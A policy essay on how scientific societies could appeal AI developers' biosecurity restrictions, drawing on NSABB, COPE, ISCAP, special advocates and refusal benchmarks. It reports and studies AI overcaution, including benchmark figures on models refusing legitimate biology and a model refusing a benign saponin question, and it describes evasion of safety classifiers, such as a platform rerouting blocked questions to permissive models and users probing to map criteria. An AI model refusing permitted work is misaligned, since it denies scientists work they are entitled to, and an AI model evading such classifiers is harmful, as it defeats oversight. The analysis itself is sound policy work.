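NSABB could not stop a journal from publishing, but its advice helped delay two important papers for months and persuaded reluctant authors to revise them. This does not prove that the journals would have followed the advice, because they had made their cooperation depend on a sharing plan, and the board changed its advice before either had to defy it.

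Editors and developers also have more reason to follow advice to restrict information than advice to release it. An editor who published a paper despite a warning would be blamed if someone used it in an attack, whereas a developer that ignored a panel's advice to answer more toxicology questions would face little such blame. The bird flu case is therefore weak support for using an advisory panel mainly to correct excessive restrictions. Such a panel would need at least some binding power, or the developer would need a strong duty to explain its refusals.

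Harris found that the government had asked NSABB about only six papers in more than a decade. In 2005, the board considered work recreating the 1918 flu virus and decided not to recommend withholding the details. Its test supports open communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk, or the danger is so great that no benefit could justify it. The board has had too few cases to show how consistently its members apply this test.

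That test would still be useful to an AI panel. A developer would have to show that a blocked class of answers met one of the two conditions, not just that it was vaguely connected to a dangerous subject. The panel would need to consider what a model adds by explaining and combining published facts, since a model may give more help than any of its sources.

### Complaints against editors

An author who thinks a journal has handled a paper unfairly can complain to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that thousands of journals have joined voluntarily. COPE hears complaints only about its members and expects the author to go through the journal's own complaints procedure first. It then asks the journal for its account and considers whether the editors broke COPE's guidance or their own policies, for example by ignoring a referee's conflict of interest or failing to answer a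 complaint.

COPE can advise a journal to correct its procedures and, in serious cases, can suspend or end the journal's membership. It does not decide whether a paper deserved publication and cannot order a journal to publish one. Its volunteers could hardly reassess papers from every discipline, and editors would lose much of their independence if an outside body could overrule them on content. Leading journals also reject most of the papers they receive, so a great many authors would appeal if they could do so on the merits.

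This narrow standard of review does less harm in publishing than it would in AI, because a rejected author can try another journal. The smallpox paper that Harris describes was published elsewhere after being rejected. A virologist has only a few leading AI developers to choose from, and the largest ones restrict similar subjects.

If a developer never answered a laboratory's application for trusted access, a body like COPE could find that the developer had broken its own procedure and tell it to consider the application properly. But such a body couldn't help a toxicologist who objects to the criteria themselves.

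### Scientists who draw the line themselves

A panel that reviews the substance of an AI developer's rule needs something to compare the rule with, preferably a standard that the developer did not write. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February 2026 by a group of 12 researchers, offers a possible starting point. It calls for governments and research funders to restrict access to a narrow set of data about pathogens, while leaving almost all other biological data open.

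Press reports exaggerated the support for this plan. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed it. According to the abstract in *Science*, they had endorsed an earlier appeal, issued after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. That appeal called for controls on access to data, but the detailed plan is the work of the paper's 12 authors, four of whom had also joined the appeal.

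*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by an overlapping group, sets out five "Biosecurity Data Levels" based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most of biology | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
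| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the ability to jump between species | Users prove who they are |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
| 4 | How altered viruses could become more dangerous than natural ones | Screening in advance, with the tightest security |

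There is some evidence that controlling data affects what models can do. The developers of two specialised biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Researchers then trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had excluded, and its performance improved. Anyone who can download both the model and the missing data can therefore reverse the filtering, so it works better when those data are hard to obtain.

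Under the plan, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write clear rules. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, and an institutional or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to a neutral body, an option that is unusual in this field. Bloomfield and colleagues contrast this process with NIH's committees on access to human genetic data, which can take months and whose decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal.

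### Using the levels to judge an AI developer

The levels would be most useful for reviewing data filtering. If a developer removed all virology from its training data, a panel could ask why it had treated level 0 material like level 4. If it removed only data from the highest levels, the panel could reasonably ask for less explanation. A virologist could also point out that the proposal includes controlled access for legitimate researchers even at level 4, which is an argument for trusted access with a right of appeal.

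The levels would be less reliable for judging a chatbot's answers. The scheme covers only pathogens, and its examples are nearly all viral, so toxicology generally falls into level 0, which requires no restriction, even though some toxicology questions are plainly dangerous. The levels do not cover chemistry or computer security at all. The scheme also applies only to newly created data, whereas large language models have learned mostly from material already public. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios that the concern was not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

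The paper that proposes the classification calls it preliminary. The classification assumes that a model needs experimental data on what a virus does to predict dangerous traits. Some models already make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone, and if they keep improving, data at the lower levels could become more dangerous than their classification indicates. A panel that treated the levels as settled could approve a restriction that was too loose or reject one that had become necessary.

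According to the blog post *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a report from the US National Academies recommends measures that take effect when specific warning signs appear, rather than blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. The report predates the *Science* paper, but a panel that followed the report's advice would ask a developer what had happened to justify a rule.

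A blogger at the University of Virginia who admires the proposal raises a more practical doubt. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) asks how the levels would have worked in the first days of that outbreak, when scientists urgently needed data on a new human virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. But somebody has to decide when an outbreak is significant, and that decision may depend on the early data. A panel using the levels would need the power to suspend a restriction within hours, with the approval of only one or two members, and review the decision once the emergency was clearer.

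## Reviewing criteria that cannot be published

Anyone can read the Biosecurity Data Levels, because a broad list of sensitive topics does not help an attacker much. A developer's hazard criteria are far more detailed, and their exact wording might show a poisoner how to pass for a toxicology student. But a toxicologist appealing a restriction has to guess what to argue against if they can read neither the rule nor the evidence behind it.

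Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because any user can send Fable 5 a series of questions and note which ones go to a weaker model, as one blogger did with 120 exam questions in June. A patient attacker could map the criteria this way from several accounts. Hiding the wording slows the attacker down and gives the developer a chance to notice the attempt. These benefits have some value, but not enough to justify hiding everything about the criteria from the scientists they affect.

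### What to disclose, and to whom

Developers withhold material for several reasons, not all of them related to safety. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted account of its protections against biological and other weapons, gives three: some material was proprietary, some could help attackers, and some was preliminary analysis. Of these, only the risk of helping attackers justifies withholding a rule from a toxicologist who wants to challenge it. A reviewing body should therefore require the developer to give its reason for each redaction.

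With commercial secrets set aside, the rest could be sorted roughly like this.

| Who may see it | Material |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The restricted fields, the purpose of each rule, who approved it and when, how the developer tests its classifier, overall error rates |
| Vetted reviewers | The exact rules, borderline examples, hazardous test questions, records of attempted misuse |
| Normally nobody outside the developer | The classifier's weights, working methods of evading it, complete hazardous answers, other users' identities |

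Developers already publish part of the top row. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has sections on its real-time classifiers, later monitoring of conversations, access controls and rewards for people who find flaws. The company evidently thinks it can describe the kinds of safeguards it uses without weakening them.

The middle row is harder. When Anthropic rewrote its biology rules in August, it described benign uses in detail. A toxicologist would learn a lot from those descriptions, but an attacker could also use them to make a harmful request look benign. The company could publish a broad version ("questions about how an approved drug causes its side effects") and show reviewers the precise one.

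Even reviewers usually don't need the material in the bottom row. An expert may have to read a few of the model's answers to decide whether a blocked answer adds anything to what a textbook says, but the developer can remove the most dangerous step first. Reviewers can judge whether the classifier's rules are reasonable without a working method of evading it.

### Tests that outsiders cannot check

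Hazard criteria rest partly on tests of what a model can do, and developers keep most of those tests private. The anonymous biologist published by Cremieux objected to this in June. Fable 5's system card reported results on tasks such as designing RNA sequences and evading the screening of DNA orders. The biologist wanted to know what data went into these tasks, how Anthropic ran them, what the model produced and how staff graded it. The biologist argued that loose reporting might be acceptable for a maths score but not for tests used to justify blocking a whole science.

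Other researchers have had the same difficulty. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of* analyzed earlier models' published results and found that readers could clearly interpret only the automatically graded question-and-answer tests. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

There are good reasons to keep the test questions themselves secret. A published question can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then show only that the model has memorised the answer. Some answers are also dangerous in themselves. SecureBio, which writes and runs such tests, keeps one set of tasks that it shares with nobody and compares models' scores on it with their scores on the others. It also withholds the solutions to its private tests from AI companies and gives them only summary statistics,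 so that the companies cannot train a model to do well on particular tasks.

This reply doesn't cover the biologist's questions about method. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, including what each test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected its decisions. A developer can report all of this while keeping the test questions secret.

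Criticism based on such details can be specific. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on LessWrong, used only public evidence and examined the same kind of RNA task that had frustrated the biologist. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model had a two-hour limit and an allowance of one million tokens (the units of text a model processes), worth about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, so the score may understate what the model can do. They also noted that only three experts had given feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons.

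The reviewers still agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably could not replace the experts needed to make a novel weapon. But if the reviewers are right about the RNA task, the correction would support tighter restrictions, which the biologist did not intend.

Published methods would not have revealed mistakes like those the biologist found in Anthropic's open benchmark. Someone who knows the subject has to read the questions, in private if necessary.

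### Appeals against government secrecy

The US government has dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s. Its Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) decides whether documents that an agency has classified should stay secret. The panel's members come from within the government. In 2003, they represented the Departments of Defense, State and Justice, the director of central intelligence, the National Archives and the National Security Council, according to ISCAP's *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003).

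A member of the public first asks an agency to review a particular document. If the agency refuses to release it, the requester appeals within the agency and then to the panel. ISCAP (2019) explains that requesters can also go to the panel if the agency leaves the original request unanswered for a year, or the internal appeal for 180 days. The panel examines the document and makes its own judgement by majority vote. Requesters therefore do not have to rebut evidence they cannot see, which leaves them at less of a disadvantage than one might expect.

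The panel's rulings are strong compared with those of other bodies that an AI developer might copy. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), written by the director of the office that administers the panel, says the rulings bind the whole government, can be appealed only to the President, and are always public. Agencies must also work each ruling into the guides their staff use to classify new documents. A classification guide is much like a set of hazard criteria, so this is close to what the toxicologist needs, a decision about one item that changes the rule for the next.

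The panel often rules against the agencies. An early count of 1,195 documents, in the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, shows that the panel released 24% in full and 40% in part, and left the other 36% unchanged. By late 2015 it had reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 (about 75%), including 694 in full, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). Together, the two counts imply a rate of roughly 85% for documents reviewed after the early count.

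These figures do not mean that agencies wrongly classify three-quarters of their secrets, because requesters choose which documents to appeal, many of the documents are old, and a partial release may amount to a few lines. But the panel has released material on serious subjects. The National Security Archive's *Interagency Panel Grants Archive Appeal, Also Releases 9/11 and Taiwan Documents* (2016) describes a batch that included information about the American discovery of a uranium enrichment programme in Taiwan in the 1970s.

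The most encouraging point for AI is that each release meant the panel had rejected the judgement of one of its own member agencies, as Aftergood (2009) points out in *Declass Panel Helps Overcome Reflexive Secrecy*. People whose job is to keep secrets do not automatically defend secrets kept by others. A panel on hazard criteria could therefore include biosecurity specialists, who would not necessarily back every restriction.

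The panel's main failing is its slowness. It decided 49 appeals in fiscal year 2010 and only 24 in 2019, while its backlog grew from 221 to 1,286. At the 2019 rate, clearing that backlog would have taken more than 50 years. The backlog still exceeded 1,200 in August 2026. More than half of those cases had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline, and ISOO has now told the panel to identify them and vote on whether to send them back. ISOO also wants the panel to look for rulings that could settle many appeals at once.

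A body reviewing AI restrictions could not function with a queue like that, because Anthropic has been releasing a new Fable model every two or three months. It would have to choose cases that test a rule, as ISCAP is only now starting to do. It should also rule against a developer that misses a deadline instead of finishing the developer's work itself.

Few people use the American system. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that a core group of researchers and historians had filed most of the appeals before the panel. Working scientists would probably leave challenges to learned societies in a similar way. Unredacted reports that some agencies have barely changed their habits in response to the panel's example, which is presumably why ISOO will now require them to prove that they have updated their guides.

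### Closed evidence in court

Courts face a harder version of the conflict because the person affected may lose their liberty. Since 1997, Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission has heard appeals from people whom the government wants to deport on national security grounds. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate reads the secret evidence and argues for the appellant in closed sessions. After reading it, the advocate may not discuss the case with the appellant without permission, and so may be unable to ask whether a damaging claim has an innocent explanation.

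In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled in *AF (No 3)* that a terrorism suspect under restrictions must be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions, even if the details stay secret. If the government will not disclose that much, it cannot rely on the evidence.

Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, an American judge may let prosecutors in a criminal case replace a secret document with a summary if the summary leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence as the document would. This would be a good test for anything a developer gives a scientist whose request it has refused. A notice that mentions only "biological risk" would fail because nobody could answer it.

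A virologist who loses access to a model has much less at stake than a person facing deportation, so a developer could reasonably offer a simpler procedure. That is harder to justify if the company suggests that the virologist's work might contribute to a weapon.

### Who controls the redactions

AI developers have already shown secret material to outsiders, though on their own terms. IntuitionLabs reports that SecureBio read Anthropic's unredacted risk assessment and the 110 further pages, then published its own findings. The LessWrong reviewers consider this kind of access, with answers to follow-up questions, the minimum for a major release. They found no sign that Anthropic had arranged anything similar for the biological and chemical risks of Mythos 5.1, although it had given outsiders an early version of the model to study other risks.

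METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has more experience with the procedure. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a pilot in which Anthropic supplied drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see exactly what would be withheld from the public. METR also obtained evidence in writing and in conversation.

This access did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR read non-public evidence, including five redacted passages, and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. Readers could not see the redacted passages, but they could read the conclusion of a reviewer that had seen them.

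A review of hazard criteria would be much less useful if the developer made the final decision on what the panel could publish. It could remove the one fact that showed a rule to be excessive and make the panel's conclusion look like opinion. Even a sincere safety objection might also protect the developer's commercial position, and readers would have to take the panel's reasons on trust.

Two existing practices would limit this. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information before publication, but gives them no authority to hide poor results. It also tells readers whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* similarly states at the start that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. A scientific panel should also send disputed redactions to someone who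 works for neither the panel nor the developer.

Access also needs a trigger that the developer does not control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could demand an outside audit but had not done so, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web's article on the company's August risk report. A scientist's challenge could trigger access instead.

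### The scientists Anthropic banned

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases of biological research that the company found worrying. Two were about changes to viruses that might make them more dangerous to people or other mammals, one was about how relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system, and two were about venoms and toxins. Anthropic banned the accounts but wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withheld their institutions and countries.

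The classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application in the first case and confined the researcher in the bird flu case to Anthropic's weakest models, but it let through most of the work in the other three cases. The smallpox-related project aimed to weaken a virus, and the toxin projects were largely therapeutic, so the classifier was not meant to catch them. Anthropic concluded that only trusted access, not a classifier, can reliably identify a user's intent in such fields.

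The simplest explanation Anthropic could give these scientists is that they violated its regional restrictions. It does not offer its models in the regions where they worked, and they had used resellers or disguised their location to gain access. Anthropic gave this violation as its reason for the bans in both toxin cases. The rule is public, so a notice could cite it in full without revealing any hazard criteria.

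That notice would be true but incomplete. A scientist could prove that the research was harmless and still lose the appeal because the account broke the regional rule. A panel should ask whether the developer would have banned the same project in a country it serves. If so, the biology is part of the reason for the ban, and the scientist should have a chance to respond to that concern.

If the bird flu researcher had worked in a supported country and used an ordinary account, Anthropic could have told them which restricted field the project fell into, that the research plan and the institution had caused concern, and which documents might settle the matter, such as a biosafety approval or a letter from the funder. It could have withheld how investigators linked accounts, which phrases triggered the classifier, and anything a government had supplied. Anthropic has already publicly described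 what these projects aimed to do and why they looked dangerous, so it could hardly claim that telling the researcher would be too risky.

The first case shows why the rest should stay secret. Anthropic banned a platform that was passing virologists' requests to Claude. The operator returned within days and later changed the software to send sensitive questions to more permissive models from other companies. A detailed explanation of how Anthropic had found the platform would have made this easier for the operator.

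Some facts can only come from the scientist. One researcher told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports to a national programme. Anthropic treated this as a warning sign. It may have been one, but it might also have been a condition of the grant or a precaution against rivals. An investigator cannot tell which from the conversation alone, and a panel cannot tell if it hears only from the investigator.

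Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication, went further than its careful wording. He told The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that the report contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Anthropic had made no such accusation. If a named scientist were ever described that way, a hearing would matter more for their reputation than for their access to Claude.

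Finding someone to hear these scientists' appeals is difficult. Anthropic's own staff investigated them and would also consider an appeal. A panel of Americans with government clearance could read more of the evidence, but a researcher at a state laboratory in a rival country might not trust it, or might get into trouble at home for writing to it. A panel drawn from several countries would be easier to approach but would probably see less intelligence, because I expect few governments would share their sources with it. It could still examine the conversations, which were Anthropic's main evidence.

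Some of the people affected would have no standing to appeal under the present rules because they had no account. The smallpox-related application came through a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. When Anthropic cut off the reseller, all of them lost access, whatever they were working on. Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so working at one of these institutions is weak evidence against any one scientist.

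### Four ways to hear a challenge

Suppose a society of toxicologists challenges a rule that blocks textbook material. The most obvious design is an appeal to a panel cleared to see the unpublished criteria. The society files its argument openly. The developer then shows the panel the rule, some borderline examples and its evidence of danger, on a computer that allows no copying. The panel questions each side separately, decides, and publishes a summary giving the result, the factual point that settled it and any dissent, much as NSABB did after its closed meeting on bird flu.

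Five more people would then know the rule, which adds little to the number who already know it. For comparison, The Next Web reports Anthropic's admission that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors whose staff used its models without the biological filters. The summaries are a subtler risk, because twenty of them together might reveal where the rule draws the line. If five members each spent ten days on a case at $1,500 a day, their fees would total $75,000. The society could not correct a mistake about toxicology made in the closed session, so at least one member should be a toxicologist.

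A sealed annex adds a full record to that summary. The panel writes down the exact rule, the evidence and its reasoning, and deposits the document with a custodian outside the company. Later panels can read it, which helps them decide similar cases consistently. The process takes only a few extra days, but a thief who reached the archive would get every ruling at once. Sealed annexes also create secret precedents, so a second society could lose an appeal because of a decision it is not allowed to read. Each annex should therefore carry a date, perhaps a year away, by which the panel must release it or explain why it is still dangerous.

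An advocate suits disputes about a particular person, such as a virologist whom a developer suspects of hiding a project's purpose. The virologist first explains the work to the advocate and supplies documents. The advocate then reads the closed file, presses the developer to disclose more and argues the virologist's case in private. The panel could reduce the difficulty that British advocates face by letting the advocate send the virologist written questions, after checking that the questions reveal nothing confidential.

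The advocate is one more person who might leak the file, and even a carefully checked question can hint at its contents. Sixty hours of the advocate's time at $400 an hour would cost $24,000, which the developer should pay. The virologist would still have to trust a stranger's judgement about evidence neither of them can discuss freely, and few lawyers know enough virology to do the advocate's job well without a scientific adviser.

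Outside testing avoids most of these problems because the criteria never leave the company. The society and the developer each propose questions, and a neutral tester with biosecurity experience sorts them into those the model should answer, those it should block and those the two sides disagree on. The tester runs all the questions through the live system and publishes only the totals. If the classifier blocked 30 of 300 questions that the model should answer, or 10%, the true rate for similar questions would probably be between about 7% and 14%, provided the 300 were a fair sample.

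The test questions need to be kept confidential, because a full list of results would show what the classifier blocks and what it allows. If two experts each spent five minutes on each of 300 questions, the work would take 50 hours in total and cost $10,000 at $200 an hour. A test can show that the developer blocks the disputed questions, but it cannot settle whether they should be blocked, because the developer may be relying on evidence of misuse that the tester has never seen.

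| Design | Leak risk | Rough cost per case | What stays unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared panel with a public summary | Moderate, and it grows as summaries accumulate | $75,000 plus staff | The scientist cannot answer closed evidence |
| Sealed annex | Low for each case, high if someone steals the archive | A few thousand dollars on top of the panel | Secret rulings can decide later cases |
| Advocate for the applicant | Moderate, through one more reader and the questions asked | $24,000 on top of the panel | The two cannot talk freely about the evidence |
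| Outside testing | Low if the questions and individual results stay private | $10,000 | The reasons for disputed blocks stay hidden |

The costs are only illustrative, but they suggest an order for using these methods. The toxicologists should begin with an outside test, which might persuade the developer to fix the obvious mistakes within weeks. Only the disputed questions, perhaps thirty rather than the whole field of toxicology, would then go to the cleared panel, which would give its reasons in a sealed annex. The advocate would be reserved for cases where a developer has cast doubt on someone's motives.

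## How a scientific field could challenge a restriction

Before a panel could hear a challenge from toxicologists, it would need rules on who can bring one, who has to prove what, how closely to examine the developer's decision, and what to order if the challenge succeeds. No AI developer has published such rules for challenges to its hazard criteria, so a panel would have to borrow most of them from the courts.

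### Who speaks for a field

American courts let an association sue on behalf of its members if at least one member could have sued alone, the dispute concerns the association's purpose, and the members need not take part individually. A scientific panel could use nearly the same test. A virology society would qualify once it showed that a developer's rule had blocked some of its members' work. The test should be easy to pass, because passing it only entitles a group to a hearing.

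Passing it would not prove that the society speaks for virology. When the June 2026 government order forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, about 100 prominent security professionals signed an open letter demanding a reversal, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. They argued that the order had taken the best models from defenders. The signatories included executives of security companies, which had a commercial interest in getting the tools back. Some of these executives had reportedly spent April warning about the dangers of Mythos.

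A person can believe, without contradiction, that a model is dangerous and that withdrawing it suddenly is a mistake. But a list of 100 signatories does not show how many people declined to sign or what the rest of the profession thinks.

Virologists disagree with one another, and a society led by people who do the restricted research might present only one side. The panel should ask the society how it decided to bring the challenge, publish the result of any vote, and invite members who disagree to send their own evidence. A split in the field should not stop the panel from hearing the challenge, because the panel needs to know what the experts disagree about.

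Many scientific societies are national, while a classifier applies the same rules to users in dozens of countries. A panel could therefore also accept challenges from a group of researchers, for example 20 people at five or more institutions, so that small fields and countries without a strong society can still bring a challenge. Scientists in countries where the developer offers no service could submit evidence too, although a change to the criteria would not give them access.

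Biosecurity groups should have standing to argue that a rule is too loose. If one society loses a challenge, another should be able to raise the same point when it has new evidence or the developer releases a substantially different model.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic currently puts the burden of proof on whoever says a subject is safe. In its September report on misuse, Anthropic said tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models were well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. For today's models, it wrote, "the evidence is no longer certain", so it restricted a wide range of biology as a precaution.

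A scientist outside the company could hardly meet that burden. According to the LessWrong *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risk "relies largely on subjective evidence". A virologist cannot refute an expert's opinion without knowing the evidence behind it.

Experiments have not settled the matter either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a review of AI in biology, describes a randomised trial in which AI gave novices no statistically significant help with laboratory tasks, and a study that found substantial help with biology done on a computer. The trial used models from mid-2025, so a developer could fairly object that it shows little about Fable 5.

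Putting the burden of proof on the developer would be no better, because it couldn't prove that answering virology questions would lead to a catastrophe until one happened. Whichever side must prove the size of the risk will lose, so the panel should divide the burden.

The developer should present its case first, because it has most of the information. It should explain what harm the rule is meant to prevent, how an answer from the model could contribute to that harm, what the model provides that a textbook or a weaker model doesn't, and why a narrower rule would not work. If it can't, the scientific society challenging the rule should win. Otherwise, the society should have to show that the rule blocks valuable work, that the information is already easy to find, or that a narrower rule would give nearly the same protection.

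In cases that are still evenly balanced, the developer should win if the worst plausible outcome is an epidemic, and the scientists should win if it is a poisoning that could harm only a few people.

### Three standards of review

A panel could ask whether the developer followed its own criteria, whether its decision was reasonable, or whether the decision was right, and the result can depend on which question the panel asks.

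| Standard | Blocking school biology in June 2026 | Blocking dual-use virology today |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its own criteria? | Yes, because Anthropic meant to block almost all biology | Yes, because virology is on its published list |
| Was the decision reasonable? | Probably, for a few weeks | Only if the developer seriously considered narrower rules |
| Was the decision right? | Probably not, if a better classifier was feasible | The panel would have to estimate the risk itself |

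Checking whether the developer followed its criteria is the easiest kind of review, but it only works if the criteria are precise enough to tell when they have been violated. Anthropic states in its help pages that Fable 5 blocks "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries, "such as virology, toxicology, drug design, and molecular design". Almost any block in those fields would fit this description. The panel would have to read the unpublished rules in confidence to find out whether the classifier had blocked more than they allow.

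American courts use a form of the reasonableness test when they review government agencies' decisions. They can overturn one if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The test would suit hazard criteria quite well, because a developer would lose if it never considered trusted access or a narrower rule, even if nobody could calculate the exact risk.

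Deciding whether the whole rule is right would take the panel beyond science, because it means judging how much risk the public should accept, and a panel has no special authority over that. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a test of how AI systems handle biology tasks, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) argue that the acceptable level of dual-use risk depends on human values and governance, so no benchmark can prescribe a single correct pattern of refusals.

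Some questions in the dispute are factual, such as whether hospital laboratories routinely use a method. The panel should decide these itself and apply the reasonableness test to the developer's judgement about risk.

### What evidence exists

A scientific society could start with its members' experiences of refusals. Bede Constantinides and the molecular biologist Joshua Quick described one in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026). They asked several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, helps laboratories remove human DNA from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and so did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quick gave the best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. This is a good example of a questionable block, but it covers only one question, and the answers were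 not graded independently.

NTI's scan provides somewhat broader evidence, reporting from interviews that safeguards "often restrict benevolent use" of AI agents for computational biology. It does not give the number of interviewees, but the previous edition, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (2026), drew on 21 experts from universities, industry and policy. The spring interviews ended around the beginning of April, two months before the launch of Fable 5, so they show that the complaint predates that model but not how common it is now.

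Three benchmarks from 2026 provide figures on refusals: Wintermute and colleagues' test, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) and *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026).

| | BioTIER, by Marshall and colleagues | BioSecBench-Refusal, by Wintermute and colleagues | RefusalBench, by Weidener and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | SecureBio | Two companies, American Wetware and LatchBio | A company, Applied Scientific Intelligence |
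| Material | 398 requests to refuse and 144 to answer | 61 tasks based on published research and 46 with a concealed hazard | 141 protein-design requests at three levels of risk |
| Systems tested | 52 models | 16 combinations of model and software | 19 models |
| Legitimate requests refused | About 0% to 24% | 7% to 74% | Under 1% to about 95% of all requests, across the three levels |
| Hazardous requests refused | 6% to 96% | 1% to 62% | |

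Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the requests in BioTIER, and each request needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review. Models should refuse 249 of the requests for almost everyone because the answers could contribute to a catastrophe. Another 149 concern dual-use research, and models should answer these for verified researchers but not for the public. The remaining 144 are harmless, although many touch on sensitive subjects, and models should always answer them.

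Most models answered more than 98% of the test's harmless questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about 24% and Claude Opus 4.7 about 21%, mostly questions bordering on dangerous subjects. These refusals would help a scientific society argue that Anthropic's safety margin is too wide, especially because the test comes from a biosecurity organisation. But the test would count against a society that wanted dual-use virology opened to everyone, because its makers think the public should not have access to that knowledge.

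The panel would also need newer results, since the study covers Claude models up to Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. Several AI firms helped fund SecureBio's benchmark, though SecureBio states that funders had no part in the design, analysis or writing. Some developers already accept the benchmark as a measure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, gives that model's refusal rate on BioTIER's high-risk requests as 64.6%, the second highest of 13 models.

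Wintermute and colleagues tested AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using data files. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks. One legitimate task was to design molecules that bind a snake toxin, much as antivenom researchers do. In one hazardous task, the request looked ordinary, but the attached file described a toxin. Each system attempted every task three times, and nearly all the systems refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

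The wording of the test's tasks partly explains this result. The legitimate tasks were full of words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous ones were written to avoid obvious warning words. The result shows that safeguards react to vocabulary and often miss hidden hazards. Developers' filters also did most of the blocking. They stopped 40% of the legitimate tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4%.

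A society could strengthen its case by noting that the legitimate tasks came from published papers. Wintermute and colleagues point out that a system that refuses these tasks is stricter than the journals that printed the research. However, they do not consider the tasks perfectly safe, and their companies would benefit from looser rules. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, a senior author of the study, describes his daily experience with frontier AI as "one of frustration".

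RefusalBench handles the vocabulary problem better. Each set of three requests describes the same task in nearly the same words but changes the target protein, from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism or toxin. To score a model, Weidener and colleagues subtract its refusal rate on the harmless version from its refusal rate on the dual-use version. A model scores zero if it refuses every request or none.

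xAI's Grok 4.20 did best on this measure, with 0.787, although it ranked seventh for total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than those of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching dual-use requests. If Fable 5 showed the same pattern, a society could argue that the developer had blocked more science without improving safety. The developer could reply that many of the dual-use requests describe legitimate research, so refusing all of them may not be the right goal.

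Benchmarks can also give conflicting results. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of any model in RefusalBench, about 95%, but refused fewer than 30% of the high-risk requests in BioTIER. The questions, instructions and scoring all differed, and any of these might explain the gap. Either side could choose the benchmark that suited it, so the panel should settle on the test before anyone sees the results.

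### A virology society's challenge

Suppose an international virology society contests a rule that blocks public access to dual-use virology. The society submits 400 blocked requests from its members. Two virologists and a biosecurity specialist read them all and find no sign that anyone meant harm.

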